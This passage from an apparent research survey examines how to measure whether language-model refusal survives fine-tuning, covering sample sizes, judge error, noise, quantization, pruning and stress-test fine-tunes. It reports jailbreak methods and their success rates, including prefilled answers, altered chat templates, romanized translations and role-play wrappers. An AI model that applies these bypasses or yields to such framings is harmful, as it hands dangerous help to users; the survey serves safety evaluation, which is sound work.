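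Fraser and colleagues point out that a model that refuses every request would score perfectly on a harmful-request test but would be useless. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), a team that overlaps with Fraser's, argue that researchers should choose training settings by how well the model learns its task, as companies do, and report safety alongside task performance.

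Lost capability can distort a safety score. In one experiment, training Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice science questions raised its accuracy on them from 78% to 87%. Llama Guard 3 flagged 27.0% of the model's answers to harmful requests as unsafe before training and 48.7% after. But the model had begun to answer those requests with single letters too, and the guard labeled many of these meaningless answers unsafe.

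Training the same model on true-or-false questions lowered the flagged share from 27.0% to 5.2%. Models trained this way tended to give one-word answers to harmful requests. A reply of "False" contains no dangerous instructions, so the apparent improvement may have nothing to do with refusal. The researchers recommend always reporting perplexity, which helps reveal incoherent output. They also suggest rewriting harmful requests in the format of the training task, since other researchers have found that multiple-choice questions can bypass refusals.

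Conclusions about safety depended on the choice of test and judge, even when the models' answers were coherent. After training on mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original model on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another test. As Llama-3.2-1B was trained further on Alpaca, its safety score improved according to one judge and got worse according to another.

### How many prompts a two-point drop takes

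Suppose the judge is perfect and a developer wants to detect a fall in refusals of two percentage points. The best approach is to send the same prompts to both models and compare the results prompt by prompt. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives the number of prompts required:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

δ is the drop, 0.02, and σ² is the variance of the difference on one prompt. The two constants set a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop. Since the difference on any prompt is −1, 0 or 1, σ² equals d − δ², where d is the share of prompts on which the models behave differently.

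| Share of prompts with different outcomes (d) | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 2% (every change is from refusal to compliance) | about 390 |
| 5% | about 970 |
| 10% | about 1,950 |
| 20% | about 3,900 |

Larsen found that 5% to 12% of prompts changed labels across five runs at temperature 0. If one run differs from the other four, 4 of the 10 possible pairs disagree, and if the runs split three to two, 6 of the 10 do. Two tests of one unchanged model would therefore disagree on roughly 2% to 7% of prompts, which is a realistic range for d. With d at 5%, SORRY-Bench's 440 requests can reliably detect a drop of about 3 points, and the 288 requests that Cao and colleagues used can detect one of about 3.6 points.

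For example, their best-scoring version of Gemma-3-12B with a weakened internal signal answered 28 of those requests, while the original answered 21. If seven prompts changed from refusal to compliance and none changed back, a paired test gives p = 0.016, which is fairly good evidence of a real loss. If 12 changed to compliance and 5 changed to refusal, p is 0.14. The totals are the same in both cases, so researchers need results for individual prompts to tell them apart.

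Asking each question several times also helps. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, divides the variance of a score into two parts:

Var(score) = (V + S/K) / n

V is the variance between questions, S is the chance variation in answers to the same question, K is the number of answers per question and n is the number of questions. Repetition reduces only the term that contains S. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this chance variation is typically the larger source of error in paired comparisons, so averaging repeated answers can make it possible to detect differences several times smaller. Setting the temperature to 0 is a poor substitute for repetition because it changes the behavior under test and, as Miller shows, can turn variation between answers into variation between questions, which repetition can't reduce.

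These calculations are optimistic because they treat prompts as independent, although many collections contain several versions of the same request. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small, which means the true standard errors are 1.7 to 2.5 times as large. The paper recommends comparing two samples from one unchanged model, where any difference must be noise.

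Judge error raises the number again. If a judge catches a share s of harmful answers and correctly passes a share c of the others, a true change of δ appears as

δ(s + c − 1)

If a judge catches two thirds of harmful answers and never flags a safe one, a two-point rise in harmful compliance is measured as 1.3 points. Detecting the rise then takes about 2,200 prompts instead of 970, with d still at 5%. The formula also assumes that s and c stay the same after fine-tuning, which the Korean results make doubtful. If they change, the estimate will be wrong, and a larger test will make it more precise without correcting the error.

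### How many training runs it takes

Researchers who want to show that a certain kind of fine-tuning weakens refusal need to repeat the training, because the result of a single run may be due to chance. A company that only wants to know whether one particular model is safe to release doesn't need to retrain it.

The number of runs depends on how much scores vary between seeds. For Tiny Aya, the guard flagged 15.5%, 18.9% and 19.2% of Korean answers with the three seeds, a standard deviation of about 2 points. In English the figure was about 1. The nine-point range in the most extreme case from Fraser and colleagues implies about 4. For an 80% chance of detecting an average drop of two points from the original model, a researcher would need these numbers of runs:

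| Standard deviation between seeds | Training runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 5 |
| 2 points | 10 |
| 4 points | 34 |

Comparing two training datasets takes more runs, about 17 on each if the standard deviation is 2 points. Most studies use far fewer. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for each of three training recipes and found that the rate of unsafe answers to harmful requests differed by up to 2.3 points between seeds. It warns against treating small differences as stable.

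Repeating a fine-tune also doesn't show how results would differ for other starting models. Chang and colleagues varied the pre-training data, the pre-training run and the seed for safety training. The seed accounted for 19% of the variance in how often models failed to refuse jailbreaks, compared with 32% for the pre-training run and 49% for the data. Ten fine-tunes of one Llama model would therefore support a conclusion about that model, but not about chat models in general.

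### Why more prompts don't count backups

With enough prompts and an accurate judge, a developer could measure harmful compliance as precisely as desired, but only in the undisturbed model. As the toy model showed, if a backup never caught a request that the main pathway missed, no test of the undisturbed model can reveal its loss, however large the test. If the backup did catch some, a large test may detect the drop in the refusal rate. Detecting the toy model's fall from 99.9% to 98% takes about 400 prompts, but a stronger push toward compliance could cause the same fall with both pathways intact.

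Developers can get more information from each clean prompt by measuring the refusal margin as well as counting refusals. Miller recommends using next-token probabilities in this way when the first token determines the answer, because it removes random variation from sampling. The margin could give an earlier warning, but like a late probe's reading, it can't show how many detectors are left.

About two dozen prompts are enough to detect a knockout that raises harmful compliance by 30 percentage points, even if outcomes on another 5% of prompts change for unrelated reasons. People can read that many responses themselves instead of relying on a guard model.

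## Tests that corrupt the input

A knockout requires access to a model's internals, but testers can also try to disable a pathway by changing the input. They remove one cue for refusal from a harmful request while keeping its meaning, then check whether the model still refuses. If it does, something other than that cue is enough to produce a refusal. If it doesn't, either the model depended on the cue or the change disrupted more than the testers intended.

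Testers can learn about pathways only if they know what each change to the input disables. The matches below between changes and what they disable are plausible guesses, and some have more evidence than others.

| Change to the input | What it plausibly disables |
|---|---|
| Misspelled or missing key words | Recognition of particular words |
| Altered chat template | The position where the model reads out refusal |
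| An answer already begun | The decision made at the first token |
| Another language or script | Detectors learned mainly from English |
| Role-play framing | The link between recognizing harm and refusing |
| Long context | Attention to the harmful part of the prompt |

### Key words

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested whether models refuse mainly because a request contains alarming words such as "bomb." It compared harmful requests that contain such words with harmful requests from the same collection that don't. Qwen2.5-1.5B refused all 120 requests of each kind. SmolLM2-1.7B, which refuses less often in general, refused 66% of those with alarming words and 59% of those without. Neither model's refusals depended much on vocabulary, although the two sets contained different requests rather than edited versions of the same ones.

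Misspelling the key words would keep everything else the same, but it can make a request harder to understand. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) tested 18 open models and found that realistic typos lowered their accuracy on ordinary tasks. So if a model answers a misspelled request, testers need to check that it understood the question. Perturbation probing, described earlier, uses small changes like these to find neurons rather than to test for backups.

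### The chat template

In *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how much refusal in six models depends on the fixed chat-template tokens just before the model's answer. They ran each model on a harmful request, but replaced the information its attention heads took from either the request or the template with what they took when the request was harmless. Replacing the template information in a few important heads moved the models much closer to complying. Replacing the request information had much less effect, even across many heads.

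*Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) reported that adding one character to the end of the template broke refusal in six of eight open models. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) made models with up to 3 billion parameters more resistant to jailbreaks by adding short reflections on values to their pre-training data. But when they replaced the special token that introduces the assistant's answer with an ordinary word, refusal broke down in every version, and it fell most in the versions trained with the added reflections.

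The same change hardly affected the models' choices in moral dilemmas. One safety behavior can depend on the template while another does not, so testers need to test every behavior they care about under each corruption.

### An answer already begun

Writing the start of the model's answer for it skips the first token, where refusal is usually decided. This method got past the backups of the fail-closed Llama. Kwon supplied a short agreeable opening and counted refusals in the text that followed.

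| Model | Refused, plain request | Refused, answer begun |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 98% | 5% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 63% | 0% |
| Phi-3-mini-3.8B | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98% | 24% |
| Phi-3-medium-14B | 100% | 15% |

*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (2026) got harmful answers this way from all 50 models it tested, often more than 95% of the time. This is likely because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) cites a finding by Qi and colleagues that aligned and unaligned models differ most in the probabilities they give to those tokens.

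Supplying the opening of an answer works mostly because language models continue whatever text they are given. In a control experiment, Kwon blocked attention from the early part of the answer to the supplied words. The share of answers with harmful content fell from 51% to 18% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 64% to 25% in the base model, which has no safety training to disable. Blocking the same amount of attention to other parts of the prompt had almost no effect in either model. The supplied opening adds a strong push toward compliance that could overwhelm a working backup, so harmful answers are doubtful evidence that it disables one pathway, the first-token decision, and that these models have no backup.

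### Other languages and scripts

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated 385 harmful requests into 18 languages. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct failed to refuse about 8% of them in widely used languages such as Spanish and Chinese, but 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba. They also varied how they rendered each language. The table gives the share of requests that the model didn't refuse.

| Language and model | Translated | Translated back and forth | Written in Latin letters |
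|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi, Llama-3.1-8B | 15% | 48% | 99% |
| Korean, Aya-Expanse-8B | 14% | 51% | 98% |

Both models refused most of the translated requests, so they could recognize harm in Hindi and Korean. They almost never refused when the same sentences appeared in an unfamiliar script.

Ifebi and colleagues used probes to test whether a model had failed to detect the harm or had detected it without refusing. For all but the least-resourced languages, probes could still distinguish translated harmful requests from harmless ones, but the activations for harmful requests often didn't extend far enough along the refusal direction to trigger a refusal. In Yoruba and Zulu, probes on late layers did little better than chance, which suggests the models barely detected the harm. The researchers think writing a language in Latin letters has a similar effect.

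The percentages probably overstate the danger. The researchers counted a response as a failure to refuse whenever a guard model didn't label it a refusal, and they checked coherence only by language, characters and length. If a model misread a Yoruba request and wrote something fluent but irrelevant, that would count as a failure.

### Long context

A long prompt might weaken refusal by drawing attention away from the harmful part. An attention head divides a fixed total of 1 among all the tokens it reads, giving token j the share

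wⱼ = e^(sⱼ) / Σ e^(sᵢ)

where s is a relevance score. Suppose a harmful word scores 6 and every other token scores 0. Since e⁶ is about 403, the word gets 80% of the attention in a prompt with 100 other tokens and 4% in one with 10,000. Real heads may score relevant words much higher, so the dilution could be far smaller. Long prompts also make ordinary questions harder to answer. To control for this, testers could put a harmless question in the same place and see whether the model still answers it correctly.

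### Corrupt-and-restore

When a corruption stops a model from refusing, researchers with access to its internals can look for the part of the computation responsible. They use activation patching to copy one activation from a run on the clean request into a run on the corrupted one. If m is the refusal margin, the share restored is

(m with the copied activation − m corrupted) / (m clean − m corrupted)

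If the margin is 5 on the clean request, −3 on the corrupted one and 1 after copying, then copying restores 4 of the 8 points lost, or 50%. The model refuses again because the margin is above zero. Restoring half of the lost margin can therefore bring back every refusal, so researchers should report both the share restored and the refusal rate.

It matters which layer and tokens the activations are copied from. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) searched for the smallest set of changes that would make a jailbroken model refuse. In early layers, the search mostly selected tokens in the request. By the middle layers, it tended to select the template tokens after the request, though it still selected some request tokens. Copying only the template activations in an early layer could therefore fail even if the pathway is intact.

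Restoration can also succeed for the wrong reason. Kwon began an answer for Qwen2.5-1.5B, then replaced the activation at the start of the answer with an average from harmful requests. Refusal returned in 100% of cases, but it did so with an average from harmless requests too, so the swap had merely disrupted the answer. A more careful version added the difference between the model's average state when refusing and when complying. This restored 74% of refusals on new requests, while a random change of the same size restored none. It raised refusal of harmless requests only from 12% to 18%.

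### The role-play study

*The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (Chowdhury, Chang and Li, 2026) applied these ideas to four role-play "wrappers," which presented a harmful request as part of academic threat analysis, military intelligence, a security exercise or historical research. Without a wrapper, the refusal rate was between 41.0% and 99.4%, depending on the model and the collection of requests. Averaged over the four wrappers, it fell to between 0% and 10.4%.

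For three of the four models, that comparison changed the system message as well as the wrapper, because only the plain requests came with a generic one. A second experiment kept the system message the same and separately added each wrapper's persona, scenario, and suffix containing the task and rules. The table shows averages for Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B.

| Parts present | Harmful compliance |
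|---|---|
| None | 13.9% |
| Persona | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 19.3% |
| Suffix | 26.4% |
| Scenario and suffix | 65.8% |
| All three | 80.2% |

The scenario alone adds 5.4 points and the suffix alone adds 12.5, but together they add 51.9. This could happen if the model had two pathways and each part disabled one, but also if it had a single pathway with a refusal margin of 3 and each part lowered the margin by 2. In the larger four-model version of the experiment, the judge's scores were uncertain for 16% of responses, and reassigning those responses in the least favorable way could eliminate the extra effect of the combination.

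To see what the wrappers changed internally, the researchers paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and took the difference in average activations, as in the search for a refusal direction. Call this contrast r without a wrapper and δ with one. The share of the original contrast that survives is

δᵀr / rᵀr

If r = (4, 0) and δ = (1, 1), the share is 4/16, or 0.25. For AdvBench requests that the models stopped refusing, the share in late layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens just before the answer. When the models still refused, the share just before the answer was 0.26 to 0.30. Part of the gap between the two positions is unavoidable because a model processes text from left to right, so a suffix can't affect its activations on the request before it.

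The researchers then tried to repair the damage at one layer by adding back the missing contrast, multiplied by a strength α:

h′ = h + α(r − δ)

At its best setting, the repair restored Llama's refusal rate to 100% under every wrapper. The results were much less even for Qwen3-14B, which had refused none of the wrapped requests before the repair.

| Requests | Wrapper | Largest rise in refusal after repair |
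|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Historical | 100.0 points |
| AdvBench | Security exercise | 99.2 points |
| AdvBench | Military | 0.2 points |
| HarmBench | Academic | 26.5 points |

The military wrapper may have disabled something else in Qwen3 that the repair didn't fix, such as a later step, or the average difference may have poorly described the wrapper's effect. The same method restored refusal to 100% in the other three models on AdvBench, so the wrapper isn't unusually hard to repair in general.

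The successful repairs also call for some caution. Chowdhury and colleagues tested each repair on the same requests they used to build it, and they report the best result from a search over layers and strengths. They don't report how the repair affected harmless requests. A related edit, meant to undo the effect of the scenario, raised refusal of harmless requests by 87.4 points in Gemma. A repair could likewise restore refusal by making the model refuse nearly everything.

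### Why repair and removal differ

The researchers also tried the opposite experiment: for plain requests that Qwen3 refused, they removed the part of its activations along r at one layer. On AdvBench, refusal fell by at most 6.4 points. Restoring the signal brings back nearly every refusal, so the small effect of removing it needs an explanation.

Part of the answer is that repair and removal aren't opposites. Suppose harmless requests have an average activation of (2, 2) with or without a wrapper, while harmful requests average (6, 2) without a wrapper and (3, 3) with one. The contrasts are then (4, 0) and (1, 1), as before. Repair with α = 1 adds (3, −1), which turns (3, 3) back into (6, 2). Removal turns (6, 2) into (0, 2), which matches neither the wrapped harmful average of (3, 3) nor the harmless average of (2, 2).

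The removal had its strongest effects at strengths of 2 to 3, where it reverses the signal instead of just removing it. At a strength of 2, for example, it turns (6, 2) into (−6, 2). In Llama, a reversal of this kind stopped about 95% of refusals on AdvBench, but Qwen3 kept refusing almost every request even at a strength of 2.5.

Backup pathways could explain this. If either of two pathways is enough to produce refusal, restoring one brings refusal back, while disabling one changes nothing. But later layers could also have rebuilt the signal, which is why researchers usually remove a refusal direction at every layer. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) notes that adding a refusal direction requires intervening at only one layer. Repeating the Qwen3 experiment at every layer would help separate the two explanations.

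The asymmetry also appears when the operations really are opposites. The researchers swapped the outputs of the same components in Llama between prompts with and without one part of the security-exercise wrapper, using 258 requests set aside for testing.

| Components swapped | Wrapper part | Harmful compliance when its effect is taken out | When its effect is put in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads in layer 15 | Scenario | −56.2 points | +20.5 points |
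| Three heads in layer 12 | Suffix | −29.5 points | +1.2 points |
| MLP in layer 10 | Suffix | −33.3 points | +10.9 points |

At all three sites, restoring refusal was easier than removing it. This is expected if several components can each support a refusal, but it could also happen if the model had a wide refusal margin on the prompts without the extra part.

### A before-and-after table

Testers would look for a hidden loss by running the same corruptions on a model before and after fine-tuning. In the toy model from earlier, pathway A alone refuses 98% of harmful requests, pathway B alone refuses 95%, and fine-tuning destroys B. Corruptions rarely work every time, so suppose each one disables its target on 60% of requests.

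| Input | Harmful compliance, original | After losing B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.1% | 2% |
| Corruption that disables A | 3% | 61% |
| Corruption that disables B | 1% | 2% |
| Corruption that disables both | 60% | 61% |

The loss is obvious in the second row, even though the corruption misses its target on 40% of requests. If fine-tuning had instead made the model slightly more likely to comply with all requests, several rows would probably have risen.

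A tester who used only the corruption that disables both pathways would wrongly conclude that the original model never had a backup, because its result was 60%, and that fine-tuning had removed nothing, because the result changed little afterward.

The strongest corruptions are therefore often the least useful for detecting lost redundancy. Many original models refuse so rarely under a full role-play wrapper, or when their answer has been started for them, that there is little room for the refusal rate to fall further. Milder corruptions, under which the original model still refuses, are better candidates. Examples include wording harmful requests without alarming words, translating them into widely used languages, or using only one part of a role-play wrapper.

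Minder's team trained its models further on 60,000 chemistry examples, and compliance with plain harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. When the team mixed in 3,000 safety examples, compliance stayed at about 2%. The models trained on this mixture are good candidates for a hidden loss because their scores on plain requests hardly changed. But the altered template wouldn't reveal one, since it already broke refusal before the chemistry training.

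The numbers in such a table also vary with the random seed. Cao and colleagues found that three runs of the same fine-tune typically differed by 5 points in harmful compliance and sometimes by as much as 26.

### When the corruption changes the request

All of these tests depend on the corrupted request keeping its original meaning. Translation can change that meaning, especially when software translates a sentence three times, as in the "back and forth" column above. Role-play can change what a sensible answer would be, because a question about an attack may be reasonable in a real security exercise.

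Testers can check for some of this by applying the same corruption to matched harmless requests and seeing whether the answers remain useful. They could also ask the model to restate the corrupted request in plain English. If it can't, its failure to refuse is weak evidence about its safety pathways. The matched requests also need checking, since Chowdhury and colleagues found that one of their supposedly harmless requests was still harmful and another was garbled.

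### When developers train on the test

Corrupting the input can reveal whether a backup works only while the corruption still disables the pathway it targets. Suppose a developer adds misspelled harmful requests to the safety training, and pathway A learns to recognize them. This makes the model safer against misspelled requests, but the model will then refuse them whether or not backup pathway B still works, so the test will no longer reveal the loss of B.

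*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies, treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. The review cites tests such as LiveBench that use recent material to limit how much a model could have seen in training. Developers could similarly keep some corruptions out of training and create new ones for each round of testing. They could also check that each corruption still lowers activity in A, the known pathway, since otherwise it can't show whether B would take over.

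## Tests that disturb activations or weights

Testers with access to a model's weights can disturb the network directly by adding random noise, rounding its numbers, deleting some weights or training it a little further, then check whether it still refuses. They don't need to guess which misspelling or role-play disables a pathway. Most of these tests measure how close the model is to failing, which is related to redundancy but not the same.

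### Margin and redundancy

Suppose, as before, that pathways add to a refusal score and the model refuses when the total exceeds a threshold T. If pathway i contributes cᵢ, the refusal margin is

m = c₁ + c₂ + … − T

After losing pathway i, the model still refuses only if its margin m is larger than cᵢ. So it has functional redundancy when m exceeds the largest single contribution. A model with a single pathway can't meet this condition if T is positive, because its margin is c − T, which is less than c.

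Random noise tests something else. If it adds a random amount with standard deviation σ to the total, the model complies with probability

Φ(−m/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This depends on the sum of the contributions and not on how many pathways supply them. The table uses T = 3 and σ = 2.

| Contributions | Margin | Complies under noise | Total with the strongest pathway knocked out |
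|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6 | 0.1% | 0 (complies) |
| 6 | 3 | 7% | 0 (complies) |
| 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 7% | 4 (refuses) |
| 1.6, 1.6, 1.6 | 1.8 | 18% | 3.2 (refuses) |

The model that performs best under noise has no backup, while the one that performs worst has two. The two models in between get the same results under noise, but only one still works after a knockout.

A noise test can still give a warning. If fine-tuning destroyed one of the third model's detectors, the margin would fall to 1 and compliance under noise would rise to 31%. But the test would give the same result if fine-tuning weakened the second model's single pathway from 6 to 4.

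*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) supports the noise formula for reward models, which score answers numerically. Rounding their weights sometimes reversed which of two answers scored higher. In 30 combinations of model and rounding method, 89% to 100% of the reversals involved a margin smaller than twice the noise scale. The formula worked less well for judges that write out their verdicts, so it may also apply only roughly to refusal.

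### Noise in activations

In *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the activations of one layer at a time while 12 open models responded to 100 harmful requests. They rescaled each noise vector to have the same mean and standard deviation as the activation vector. This is a large perturbation, because it makes the noise vector exactly as long as the activation vector.

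Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 41% of the requests when Gu and colleagues added noise to its most vulnerable layer, and almost none without noise. The base model answered 69% under the same treatment. Gu and colleagues also report 96% for the chat model, but this counts a request if noise in any of the 32 layers produced a harmful answer. Even a 10% chance per layer would give 97% if the attempts were independent, so the single-layer figure is a better guide to the margin.

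When the researchers aimed the disturbance to make a harmful opening more likely, without enlarging it, the chat model's figure rose from 41% to 82%. Random noise hardly pushes against a refusal direction unless the noise is very large, because Llama's activations have 4,096 dimensions and a random vector of length 1 typically extends only about 1/64 along any given direction. In *Angular Steering* (2025), rotating activations within a plane of two random directions had little or no effect on five of six models. A model can depend entirely on one direction and still pass such a test.

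### The safe region around a model's weights

Testers can add noise to the weights instead. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, did this with four chat models, scaling the noise in each layer to the size of that layer's weights. Compliance with harmful requests stayed low while the noise was small, then rose abruptly. They called the flat region a "safety basin." General ability declined gradually as soon as the weights changed.

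The VISAGE score is the percentage of harmful requests a model doesn't answer, averaged over noise levels from zero to half the size of the weights. A model that answers no harmful requests until the noise reaches 0.4 times the size of the weights, and all of them beyond that, scores 80. A model that answers 20% of them at every noise level also scores 80, so the score doesn't distinguish a model that is safe until the noise is large from one that is partly unsafe even without noise.

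The four models complied with between 0.2% and 2.5% of 520 plain harmful requests, but their VISAGE scores differed more. Llama 2 scored 85.3 and Vicuna 73.3. Peng and colleagues argue that the score predicts how well safety survives fine-tuning. The evidence for this is thin, because both models failed after training on ten harmful examples, with compliance rates of 85.2% for Llama 2 and 89.2% for Vicuna. Elsewhere, the paper gives Vicuna a score of 77.4, apparently under the same conditions.

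The VISAGE score also depends on the system prompt. Removing the prompt lowered the score of one version of Mistral-7B from 74.1 to 20.8. Comparing scores from before and after fine-tuning, as *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) did for repaired models, therefore requires keeping the prompt the same.

### Training for a flatter region

If safety depends on the surrounding region of weight space, developers could train for it. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, did so with *zeroth-order optimization*, which estimates how to change the weights by testing the model at randomly disturbed settings. If f is the safety loss, θ the weights, v a random direction and β a small step, the estimated gradient is

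[f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / 2β × v

On average, following this estimate lowers the loss across a neighborhood of θ instead of only at θ itself. For small noise of size ρ, the average loss nearby exceeds the loss at a minimum by about

½ρ² × (sum of the curvatures)

In one dimension with ρ = 0.1, a curvature of 20 adds 0.1 to the loss and a curvature of 2 adds 0.01, so the method favors flat minima.

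The researchers gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 100 steps of ordinary safety training and then ten zeroth-order steps. They then disturbed the model in several ways and measured harmful compliance with three judges. The table shows results from one of the judges, the HarmBench classifier.

| Disturbance | Original | After safety training | After ten zeroth-order steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
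| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 21.0% | 9.0% | 6.7% |
| Weights and activations rounded to 4 bits | 25.7% | 14.7% | 14.0% |
| Weight noise (σ = 2) | 16.7% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| Activation noise (10% of normal spread) | 25.7% | 21.1% | 19.7% |

Most of the improvement came from the ordinary safety training. The last ten steps left the clean score unchanged and slightly lowered compliance under three of the four disturbances. Extra training alone doesn't seem to explain this drop, since ten more ordinary steps helped less. But the gains are small, because the published rates fit a test of 300 requests, which would make the largest gain in the table about seven requests. The score didn't change under weight noise, the disturbance most like the ones used in the training.

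The team also tried limiting the zeroth-order steps to a few layers, chosen in three ways. All three versions complied with 7.0% of requests before 4-bit rounding, but with 9.0%, 11.3% and 13.7% after it. Equal scores before rounding evidently don't guarantee equal scores afterward, though chance in the rounding could account for some of the spread.

Zeroth-order training rewards a larger margin, and either strengthening one pathway or adding a second would provide it. So none of this shows that the flatter models gained a backup pathway.

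### Lower numerical precision

Companies often round weights to make a model smaller, and a 4-bit copy allows each weight only 16 values. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, shows why the results are hard to interpret when rounding is used as a noise test, even though existing tools make it look convenient.

Rounding Llama-3.2-3B's weights to 4 bits made it safer by the usual measure, cutting the share of 400 jailbreak prompts it complied with from 45.0% to 34.8%. In a different test, where the researcher started a compliant answer for the model to continue, rounding raised Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful continuations from 18.0% to 24.2%.

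Kaya built altered versions of each model to test whether any disturbance the size of the exact rounding error, E, would have the same effect. Some versions added E in a shuffled order, some added random noise of equal size, and one subtracted E. Others added half of E or twice E.

| Disturbance | Llama-3.2-3B, change in compliance | Qwen2.5-3B, change in harmful continuations |
|---|---|---|
| Actual rounding | −10.3 points | +6.2 points |
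| Average of six random versions | −1.1 | +0.4 |
| Rounding error reversed | +3.7 | −3.0 |

The effect grew roughly in proportion to the amount of E. Half of E lowered Llama's compliance by 5.8 points, while the model's predictions of ordinary text hardly changed. The shift therefore depended more on the particular pattern of rounding errors than on their size.

Rounding complicates comparisons before and after fine-tuning because the two models have different weights and therefore different rounding errors. A difference in refusal might come from these errors instead of a lost margin. Testers can avoid this by adding the same random noise to both models, but they need many draws. In Llama, the six random versions changed compliance by between −7.3 and +6.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 5. Reducing the standard error of the average to 1 point would take about 25 draws.

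Average refusal rates can also hide how many individual responses changed. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) rounded the KV cache, the attention data a model stores as it reads and writes. At 4 bits, Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell only from 35.6% to 33.4%, but the model answered 20.2% of the requests it had previously refused. It must therefore have started refusing many requests it had previously answered.

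### Pruning

Pruning sets some weights to zero. It is another noise test if testers choose the weights at random, and a knockout if they choose weights that serve a particular function.

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) pruned the weights that help a model write harmful answers, instead of those that make it refuse. They scored each weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, which estimates how much deleting the weight would raise that loss. They spared weights that also scored highly on ordinary tasks. Removing 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in an 8-billion-parameter model, greatly reduced harmful answers under jailbreaks. Deleting the next-ranked weights or random weights of similar magnitude didn't have the same effect.

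The researchers then combined this pruning with a second knockout that removed refusal. Models that had lost only refusal gave harmful answers, but models that had also been pruned often produced incoherent text. The pruned models thus had two protections, refusal and a reduced ability to write harmful answers, and the second still worked after refusal was removed.

The second protection could also disappear unnoticed. Orgad and colleagues found that training on a few harmful examples largely restored the ability. If benign fine-tuning did the same, a clean test would miss it, because the model would still refuse.

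### A short fine-tune as a stress test

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested language models under harsher conditions than expected in use, as engineers do with buildings and machines. They used eight methods to remove hazardous biological knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then tried to bring it back with prompts and with changes to the model. The best removal method lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 70% to 26%, about what guessing would give. The strongest prompt attack raised accuracy only to 28%, but the strongest change to the model raised it to 66%. Fine-tuning undid the removal methods within 16 steps.

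These tests are useful even for models whose weights stay private. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning attacks usually succeeded more than the best prompt attacks, and that the success rates of the two tended to rise together. Fine-tuning a model could therefore help detect weaknesses to prompts nobody has tried yet.

But a stress test can be too strong to compare models. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) attacked 21 open models in nine ways, searching over 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. It kept only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by no more than 10%. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the worst attack raised every model above 0.74, including five with special defenses. If a model and its fine-tuned version both fail this badly, the test can't show which had the larger margin.

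Benign fine-tuning is a milder way to disturb a model's weights. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different kinds of text and then gave them similar safety training. The models compared at this stage all complied with almost no harmful requests. After further training on the GSM8K mathematics problems, they differed clearly in how often they complied.

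| Pre-training text | Harmful compliance after mathematics training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safe text, plus harmful text rewritten with context | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusal | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, plus tags marking harmful text | about 8% |

Removing all harmful text from pre-training made the result worse. Maini and colleagues think this is because those models never learned to handle such material. The timing of the tags also mattered. When the team introduced them only after pre-training, compliance after the mathematics training was about 30%.

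The experiment shows that the models at the bottom of the table have more margin against this kind of training, but not that they have more redundancy. They might have several ways to refuse, or a single one that mathematics training weakens less.

The results give some reason to suspect that the safety-pretrained model has a second protection that the ordinary one lacks. Before the later safety training, the ordinary base model gave harmful completions 44% of the time and the safety-pretrained one 11%. After mathematics training, both returned to near those rates, at 38.8% and about 8%. The comparison is rough because the base models received differently worded prompts, but the results are what one would expect if mathematics training removed most of the later safety training and exposed the effects of pre-training.

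Researchers could test this with a knockout, removing the refusal direction from both models before the mathematics training and checking whether the safety-pretrained model still declines to help.

To look for a hidden loss of redundancy, a developer could give the original model and a customer's version the same short fine-tune and count how many steps each takes to start complying with harmful requests. If the customer's version takes fewer steps, it has lost redundancy. The test damages the model's safety behavior, so the developer would run it on a copy.

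### Controls

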